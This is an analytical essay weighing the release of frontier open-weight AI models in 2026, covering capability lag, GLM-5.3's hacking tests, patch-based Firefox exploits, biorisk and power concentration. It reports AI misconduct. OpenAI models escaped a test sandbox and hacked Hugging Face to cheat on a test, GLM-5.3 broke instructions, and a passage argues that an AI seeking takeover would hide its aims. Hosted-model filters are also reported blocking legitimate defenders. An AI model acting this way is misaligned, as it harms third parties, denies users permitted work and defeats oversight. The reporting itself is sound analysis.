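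The lag has changed less on measures of general ability. Epoch AI's average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. Raschka's release-day lags show no clear trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and, in 2026, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

A single index can be misleading. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't take this forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December, by Raschka's measure.

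A lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. If the length of task that models can handle doubles at a steady rate, then

closed model's task length ÷ open model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using data from the research organisation METR, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If hacking ability doubled every 9.8 months, the average pace Lyptus found since 2019, a lag of eight months would mean that closed models could handle hacking tasks 1.8 times as long. At the faster pace since 2024, the shorter lag of 5.7 months that Lyptus found gives a larger ratio of 2.

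*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that laboratories' internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones, especially at AI research, and are probably pulling further away. The writer works for a company that runs open-weight models for customers, and so benefits if people worry more about closed laboratories. The argument is still plausible, since developers can use their best models to build the next ones without releasing them. The full gap could also widen while open-weight models catch up with released closed ones. If the lag behind released models falls from eight months to five, but laboratories go from holding models back for one month to five, the full gap grows from nine months to ten. Outsiders can measure the lag behind released models, but they mostly have to guess how long laboratories hold models back.

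### What a lag means for safety

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before a comparable open-weight model appears. After that, anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models such as GLM-5.3 arrived.

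Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies the same reasoning to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. It puts open models about six months behind closed ones and predicts that the gap will stay that size. If the closed models are safe and the open ones are not, people would have those six months to use the closed models for warnings and planning. The argument fails if the closed models are unsafe too.

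The lag is the most time defenders have before an equally capable open-weight model is available. They need that time to fix flaws as well as find them. A hospital that takes eight months to install an update is still exposed if a comparable open-weight model arrives after five. Attackers may also gain these abilities sooner by tricking a closed model into helping them.

An open-weight model that catches up with a closed one won't necessarily cause harm. The ranges in AISI's July study had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. Defenders can download the new model too. The lag also doesn't measure how dangerous a given level of ability is. According to AISI, the gap in hacking has stayed roughly the same since July, while the abilities anyone can download have increased.

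Anyone who uses the lag for planning should consider the shortest cases as well as the average. A company that expected six months' notice of new general abilities would have been about right for Ergo, but would have had only two months with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

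## The case against releasing the most capable models

The case against releasing frontier weights rests on five claims:

1. People copy the weights, and the developer can't get the copies back.
2. The developer can't see how people use the copies, close an abuser's account or make anyone install a fix.
3. People can remove the model's safeguards.
4. The release gives a dangerous ability to people who lacked it.
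5. Those people use the ability before defenders can adapt.

The first three claims hold for any open-weight model, including small ones that nobody worries about, so opponents of a particular release have to establish the last two. Until August 2026 they relied mostly on forecasts. Then Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and several groups have since measured its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the model's 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence after two weeks of tests with selected partners.

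### What a developer gives up

Z.ai doesn't dispute the first three claims, which also appear in the risk framework that three of its staff helped Tse and colleagues write. The framework adds that one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy, so others don't need to know how to remove them.

Developers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect, so a company that adapts a model for customer service could make it less safe without noticing.

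GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak to begin with. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of those techniques worked against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.3 also refused none of the hacking tasks that the security research firm Irregular gave it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

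Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people conclude that open ones are unsafe. Irregular's result supports Anthropic's finding about GLM-5.3, but only Anthropic made the comparison with Claude, and that comparison covers only simple techniques. A skilled and patient attacker might still get help from Claude. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in real cyber operations. When such people use a hosted model, the company can at least look for them and ban them.

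### How well GLM-5.3 can attack

On 17 September CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment of GLM-5.3. It called this the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

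Other testers published more detailed results. In the table, Anthropic's counts come from Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, Irregular's come from AsiaOne, and the scores Z.ai published at launch come from a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen.

| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: build a full working exploit | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Irregular: complete a multi-stage attack on a simulated network | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 in a different set (GPT-6 Astra) |
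| Z.ai: find and confirm flaws in code (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai: turn flaws into exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai: attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai: attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 (Claude Mythos 5) |

Anthropic's result is the most worrying. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April because it thought wider access was too dangerous. If the attempts were independent, chance would often produce a difference of ten successes between two equally good models, so a difference of six is little evidence that Mythos Preview is better. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench, the model had fully exploited 21 of the 41 known flaws, and only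 one other model had fully exploited any, with two.

But by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, closed developers already had stronger models. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5, from June, at finding flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. Giving the models six hours instead of two didn't close the gap, since GLM-5.3 finished 24% more tasks and Mythos 5 finished 36% more.

Irregular's 13 scenarios, which drew on real incidents, required a model to plan an attack, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, which Irregular called the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. This result doesn't show how reliably the model could complete them again, which would probably matter to a spy who has to avoid detection but might not matter to a criminal who can try repeatedly.

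Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test scores. In another test, it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only to confirm what it had already found. A model that has memorized the correct version of a program can spot a planted error by comparison, but it can't do this with a program it has never seen. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so the effect doesn't necessarily inflate GLM-5.3's scores relative to theirs.

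### Attacks built from published fixes

A test by Epoch AI largely avoids the memory problem because it used software changes made after GLM-5.3 came out. It also tests the fifth claim, about defenders, more directly than any benchmark.

When Mozilla's programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, they put the new code in a public repository before they send the update to users. The time in between is called the patch gap. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, but someone who reads the changes carefully may be able to work out the flaw in the version everyone is still using. Security researchers have long known about this weakness, and exploiting it used to take a lot of skilled work.

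*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving that task to GLM-5.3. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model received a particular version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the public information about later changes. The researchers told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users and to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. They then left it to work alone.

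GLM-5.3 built exploits for all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Each exploit took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. Each version was current for about a week on average, so if a useful fix appeared early in that week, an attacker would have had several days to use the exploit.

The six successes are less independent than they look, because each attack also needed an unpublished flaw and the model found the same one every time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI had reported it, so the experiment doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 could break into that version or later ones. It does suggest that the model can reconstruct old flaws and also find new ones, which is a more serious ability.

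A successful attack on Firefox using GLM-5.3 cost $1,000, but the model failed against Chrome even after the researchers had spent about $100,000. How much a model like this endangers people therefore depends a great deal on the software they use. Epoch AI recommends that developers deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine.

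Mozilla can do this because it controls Firefox and can update it quickly. Organisations that install updates only a few times a year, or run software that its maker no longer supports, stay exposed for much longer.

### Who gains an ability they lacked

The fourth claim is about people with less skill or money than a government intelligence agency, which doesn't need GLM-5.3 because it already employs people who can build exploits. Tse and colleagues argue that this less-resourced group is fairly small at the frontier, because running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing and expertise. They expect the added risk to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

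Their argument fits a model like Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights need a rack of chips costing millions of dollars. It fits Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 less well, because that model has about a ninth as many weights and anyone can rent the hardware to run it. An ordinary criminal could afford an attack that costs $1,000 in computing.

Nathan Lambert points out that a hacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. The hacker would then need to find something valuable in the stolen files and turn it into money without getting caught. GLM-5.3 probably gives the most help to criminal groups that can already do all this but have lacked good exploits. A teenager with no experience gains less, though a model that can also plan attacks and write convincing messages would help with the other steps too.

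Some people accept that these models are dangerous but see little point in withholding them. Lawfare published an argument that keeping them from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. On this view, one developer's restraint changes little because someone else will soon publish an equally good model.

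The autumn of 2026 gives a rough idea of how long attackers would have to wait if one developer withheld its model. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, attackers would have waited a little over two months for something at least as good. In that time Mozilla can ship several versions of Firefox, but a hospital can't replace its old equipment. The delay would have been much longer if Moonshot had held back as well. The case against release is therefore much stronger as an argument for a rule that binds every developer than as advice to one.

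### What happened after the release

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert argued that the warnings had been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but saw them as an existing trend speeding up. Blanco likewise reported no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by that date.

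Lambert had been more cautious in April. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called an open model at that level a harder case than earlier scares over open weights, because the world's software was so plainly weak. He thought judging it properly depended on what it would take to build and run such a model.

Events in the weeks after his October article challenged his optimism. Companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency security teams were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals on suspicion that hackers had stolen billions.

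In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier article. He largely stood by it but wrote that he was nervous about it and wasn't a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry builds software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

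None of the October events shows that open weights caused harm. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw and reported it, often with a fix, so a wave of disclosures can result from defenders' work. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview, a closed model, to find thousands of flaws since April. Binance did suffer an attack, but hackers were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them, and Lambert warns against drawing strong conclusions from that industry's losses.

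*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers revealed over the summer that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. AsiaOne reports that such incidents occurred at American companies. The incidents had nothing to do with open release. They are evidence that capable AI can do damage, which is as much an argument against closed development as against open development.

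The lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence against this argument, because misuse of an open model is harder to trace. A company that hosts a model may find a criminal's conversations in its records and publish a report, but nobody at Z.ai can see what a criminal does with GLM-5.3 on rented chips, and the victim sees only the attack. Public records of AI-assisted hacking will therefore tend to feature closed models, even if criminals prefer open ones.

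How much a month without a known incident should reassure people depends on the harm they feared. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 is seriously harmful. If a harmful model had a 90% chance of causing an obvious disaster in its first month, a month without one lowers that estimate to about 9%. The estimate falls only to about 41% if the feared harm was an attack that investigators could trace to the model, and a harmful model had a 30% chance of causing one in that time.

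Lambert's evidence is therefore good against the most dramatic predictions, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". The evidence is much weaker against the claim that open models will slowly make crime cheaper and more common, which Lambert himself expects. To test that claim, researchers would need figures on successful attacks over many months and a way to tell which models the attackers used.

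### Biological weapons

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his main fear about AI is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, then use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether those models have open weights. The most dangerous one might be a secret model that only an army and a security ministry can use.

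Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may add to this risk, for the reasons in the first three claims. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but he doesn't want governments to ban open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

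Amodei worries most about biology because defence is much slower than attack. A capable enough model might help people quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to get. He estimates that defending a population would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated covid vaccines. Mozilla can write a fix and send it to 200 million Firefox users over the internet, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and injected into each person.

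This argument depends on models giving real help to people who couldn't otherwise make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. Those results don't show that the models provide such help. Many of the tests consist of biology questions, and a person who gets good answers may still fail in a laboratory.

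In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory, based on the steps biologists use to work with viruses. Half could use mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, so AI gave no measurable advantage. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

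The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because only 4 of 77 people finished in one group and 5 of 76 in the other. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, with 10 people finishing in the AI group, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant.

The trial also leaves out trained biologists, who might worry Amodei most. They already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked and might need help with only one difficult step. The models it used are now more than a year old. Researchers could repeat the trial with current models, but the results would take months, and newer models would be out by then.

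Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Open weights make waiting riskier, because a developer that learns of a danger after release can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. The biological case against release therefore rests mainly on how bad and irreversible a mistake would be, rather than on evidence that current models would cause such harm, which is thin.

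### Racing and loss of control

Other opponents worry about how openness affects the developers themselves. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) considered what happens when developers share their code, methods, data and plans. He thought the near-term effects would probably be good, since more people would benefit from AI sooner, but he worried about the period when developers come close to building AI that is much more capable than people.

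Openness lets followers catch up with the leader. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to make a new system safe to use. A nine-month lead would let it finish this work and still be first, but with a three-month lead it would have to choose between safety and staying ahead, and it might cut the work short because it expects its rivals to do the same. Bostrom also saw advantages in openness, which would make advanced AI harder for a small group to monopolise and could allow outsiders to help with safety research. He favoured openness about safety techniques in particular.

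Publishing weights gives rivals less than the sharing Bostrom had in mind, though they can still fine-tune or distil the model. It may also slow the race by cutting closed developers' profits, as Dean Ball argues. The leading closed developers would be racing one another even without open releases. Nobody has measured whether open release speeds up the race more than it slows it, so racing is a reason for concern about open release but not yet a strong argument against it.

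Tse and colleagues leave out of their framework the danger that an AI system escapes human control, which is distinct from criminal misuse. They found "no substantial evidence" that open-weight release increases this danger more than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has an interest in this conclusion, but the public record is consistent with it. AsiaOne cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies that document deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It also reports no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control, unlike the agents at American companies.

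GLM-5.3 gives some cause for concern. In one of Irregular's tests, it repeatedly output code from memory to reach the right answer, even though the researchers had explicitly told it not to. Irregular warns that the more capable a model is at hacking, the more carefully its users should treat such behaviour. Closed models break instructions too, but their developers can watch for it across all their customers.

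Astral Codex Ten argues that a lack of evidence of harm is less reassuring about AI takeover than about crime. Criminals who use open models will hack people a few at a time, so society can see the damage and respond before it becomes overwhelming. A superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would try to hide its intentions until it was ready to succeed, so waiting for visible harm could mean waiting too long. This argument also applies to closed models, because a capable AI might hide its aims from the company that built it. But a company with the only copy could still switch it off if it noticed something wrong in time.

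## The case for releasing the most capable models

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. At the time, American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter's first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights help people defend computer systems, let outsiders examine models, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and stop a few companies from taking most of the gains from AI.

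Some supporters of open weights admit that they carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since hackers can break in and outsiders can't see every failure. They conclude that governments shouldn't prohibit open weights.

The signatories don't ask any company to publish its best model. They recommend smaller, specialised models for most work and the strongest models only for the hardest problems. OpenAI and Google could therefore sign without opening their own best models, and both later signed.

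The list of signatories grew quickly. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 235 as of 2 August, and a later version, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 273. Anthropic is not among them.

Many signatories would profit from what they ask for. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that open models run on, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent them out. Hugging Face and Together AI host open models, and DoorDash and Uber buy a lot of AI and want it cheaper. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, signed too. Anthropic has the opposite interest. Artzi sees good arguments for openness but thinks commercial interests largely drive the debate. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence that the signatories are right.

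### Defending computer systems

A security team can use a capable model to find flaws in its own software or work out what an intruder has done. If the model runs on somebody else's service, filters may block these requests because they look like hacking. A team with its own copy of the weights can do the work on its own machines and train the model further on the systems the team protects.

The best-known example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed their role five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could exploit software flaws, and had weakened their refusals for the test. The test machines could reach the internet only through a program that fetches and stores software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw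 in that program and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with full internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's perspective. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers. The intruder then collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort through alerts detected the intrusion.

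The security team then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but their filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes how odd it was that a Chinese model helped an American company respond to an attack by an American model.

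The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check its free software, OpenWorker, for security flaws. One stopped partway through, and the other would continue only with a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng doesn't report how many flaws the review found, so it's hard to tell how good it was.

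Both cases show that filters can block defenders, but neither shows that defenders need frontier weights. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and still did what Hugging Face needed. Better rules for hosted models would have helped too. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, used the incident to argue that American companies shouldn't restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. Closed developers could follow that advice without publishing weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that these developers will lose security customers to Chinese competitors if they don't.

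Another remedy is vetted access, in which a developer checks who a defender is and then relaxes the filters. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme after the attack, which is late for a company that needs help during an emergency. The defender also still has to send its data to the developer, so if Hugging Face had relied on the programme, it would have sent its logs to OpenAI, whose models had broken in.

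Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. The advice is sensible, though it also suits the company's business, since it runs the main site for downloading such models. The company says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Ng goes further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, concluding that open models make defence easier and so increase safety. One incident can't establish that, because it doesn't show how often attackers benefit from the same models.

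Open models can also find software flaws before anyone attacks. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, including one in code from four decades ago. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*. But Z.ai announced these results while the weights were still private, so they are evidence that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but much weaker evidence that its public release does. Selected defenders found over 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic never published.

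In his statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where defences take years to build.

In computer security, a lot depends on who acts first. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and a model has a 90% chance of finding each one every time it scans. A company that scans three times and fixes everything it finds has about a 2% chance of leaving any flaw unfixed. If the company never scans, or can't install the fixes, an attacker with the same model finds about 18 flaws in the first scan. Some real flaws are harder to find than others, but a flaw that the model tends to miss is hard for both sides to find.

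Amodei wants tests before release to determine who would benefit. Such tests can measure a model's capabilities, but they can't show how many hospitals will install updates on time. Researchers would also need evidence on how quickly defenders act.

The signatories say that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' models. Open-weight models meet that standard against criminals who use the same models, but not against attackers who have stronger ones, as Hugging Face's attacker did. Publishing frontier weights would give defenders stronger models, but attackers would get them on the same day. Vetted access gives defenders a head start, though it can leave out small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software. The defensive argument is therefore good for open models that trail the frontier, but weaker for releasing frontier weights immediately.

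### Scrutiny and research

Researchers with a model's weights can run experiments that a hosted service rarely allows. They can record the model's internal calculations as it answers a question, change some of them and see how the answer changes. They can also test how easily retraining removes the model's safeguards. A year later, another team can repeat the experiment on the same weights, while a hosted model may have changed or been withdrawn.

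AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that users and regulators need open access to a model before they can trust it with important work. They might want to check, for example, that a coding model doesn't insert backdoors into the programs it writes. The essay also counts the modified versions that developers had shared by August 2025: more than 38,000 of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show how much people adapt open models, but not how many of the changes made a model safer, and they include any versions modified to remove refusals.

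The letter's signatories compare open models to open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison works better for finding problems than for fixing them, because outsiders can't correct a model's weights line by line as they can a program. Amodei rejects the signatories' claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

James Landay objects that the letter doesn't go far enough. He supports open weights, but he told Stanford HAI that they only answer the question "Can I run this?" He wants developers to meet the top class of the Linux Foundation's framework, which also requires the code and the training data. He would accept a thorough account of the data that outsiders can audit.

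Landay complains that some research is impossible with only a model's weights. Researchers can't study how the training data shaped the model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the data represents different groups of people. They also can't test a new design at the scale where new behaviour appears, because that requires training a large model from scratch.

He also points out that the main ideas behind today's models, including the transformer design that nearly all language models use, came from published research. This is a good argument for openness, but those ideas spread through published methods. A company can publish its methods without releasing its models' weights, or do the reverse.

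Landay wants universities to build leading systems themselves because they can plan beyond the next product and publish work for others to check. He doesn't explain who would pay. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin as fully open models, and says Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. None of these is at the frontier, but they are better than a stronger model with secret data for studying how training data affects behaviour.

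Frontier weights matter more for studying behaviour that appears only in very capable models. Nobody could have learned from a small model that GPT-5.6 Sol would break into another company to cheat on a test. But outsiders can study such behaviour without public weights. OpenAI brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess what its models had done at Hugging Face, and promised that both would publish their findings. Such reviews can also cover models that no company would ever release, including the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack. Their weakness is that the developer chooses the examiners and decides what they can see.

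### Control by users

Customers who run a model on their own machines don't have to trust the developer with their data. If a hospital uses a hosted model, the developer can promise not to read or keep its records, but the hospital has to trust that promise. If the hospital runs the model itself, it doesn't send the records to anyone. It also decides when to change versions, and no supplier can cut off its access.

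Events in June 2026 tested the last advantage. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, but its older models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

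The government never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern but that officials had mentioned a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 is based on Mythos, and the safeguards are meant to keep users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one specific instance and could get similar help from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

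Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Mythos 5 is also available again. The government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances about the model's safeguards. Both companies therefore had a strong reason to keep their hacking filters strict in July, when Hugging Face needed help.

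Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the day after the shutdown. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thinks the unusual Saturday launch was an attempt to profit from anger at Anthropic. Three days later, Z.ai published the weights, so customers could download a model that the Commerce Department couldn't switch off.

For many of Anthropic's customers, though, the best replacement was probably Opus 4.8, which did clearly better than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's coding tests. Open weights would have mattered much more if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or every American closed model. Landay sees the order as a preview of how governments could use access to AI as leverage in trade disputes, harming ordinary users in the process.

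An open model can protect a company against losing its main model without being at the frontier. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, argues that open models only need to give buyers a believable way to leave their supplier. A company whose main model disappears can do most of its work with one that is six months older, but it will have more trouble if its product depends on abilities that only the newest models have.

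Privacy often favours smaller models as well. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, exaggerates when it calls open models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, since activists managed without AI for a long time. But they have good reason to avoid services that can record their questions or block their country. A model that runs on a laptop avoids both problems. Kimi K3 needs a rack of chips, so most activists would have to rent a machine and trust its owner.

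A government can still forbid companies to use a model they have downloaded, as American officials considered doing with Chinese models, and most companies would obey. A downloaded copy also falls behind newer models. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a copy that matches them at first will handle tasks only a quarter as long as the best models can 11 months later.

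Users still depend on developers for the next version, and policies change. RedMonk, an analyst firm, classed 51% of the 96 models it tracked in September as open in some way, but noted that several developers had changed their terms between versions. Moonshot, for example, chose a more restrictive licence for K3 than for K2. Governments can also stop future releases. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports policy analysts' warnings that China may soon change its own rules.

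Users who have a model's weights can keep running it after a government orders it shut off, whether or not the order is justified. If Fable 5 had really been dangerous, the government could have cut off access within hours, but not if the weights had been open. People who think governments will mostly misuse that power should see this as a reason to release frontier models openly, while people who fear the models more should see it as a reason not to.

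### Spreading power

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat AI as a public good. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports her view in a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. If a few companies own the best models, they can set prices, choose their customers and decide which questions a model will answer. Open weights let other companies offer the same model and let users change how it behaves.

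Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, which signed the July letter, makes a similar case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He fears that a few private companies will end up deciding who can work at the frontier and which research is permissible. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he understands why this makes people want to restrict access.

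Some evidence suggests that the market is already concentrated. Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, another signatory. The figure probably leaves out models that companies run on their own machines, so the providers' share of all AI use may be smaller. Their large market share also isn't the kind of power that worries Seger, because customers can still switch between the three.

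Only rich organisations can run the largest models privately, which is the usual objection to releasing them. A small company can still rent access to a released model from several hosts. It then depends on a supplier, but if the licence lets hosts compete, no single host can exclude it or dictate the price.

Differences in computing resources matter more once everyone has the same weights. An organisation with 100,000 accelerators can run about a thousand times as many copies of a model as one with 100. If power comes from how much work an organisation can get AI to do, open weights leave most of the inequality in place. But they give the smaller organisation a model it can use without permission, which may be valuable even if its larger rival gains more.

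Open weights also don't enable most people to build the next model. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents essential tools from a few companies, but concedes that perhaps only a few well-funded firms will be able to train frontier models. It adds that the firms willing to share them may be those with other lucrative businesses, and that they may do so only for a time. Meta's shifts on open release fit that description well.

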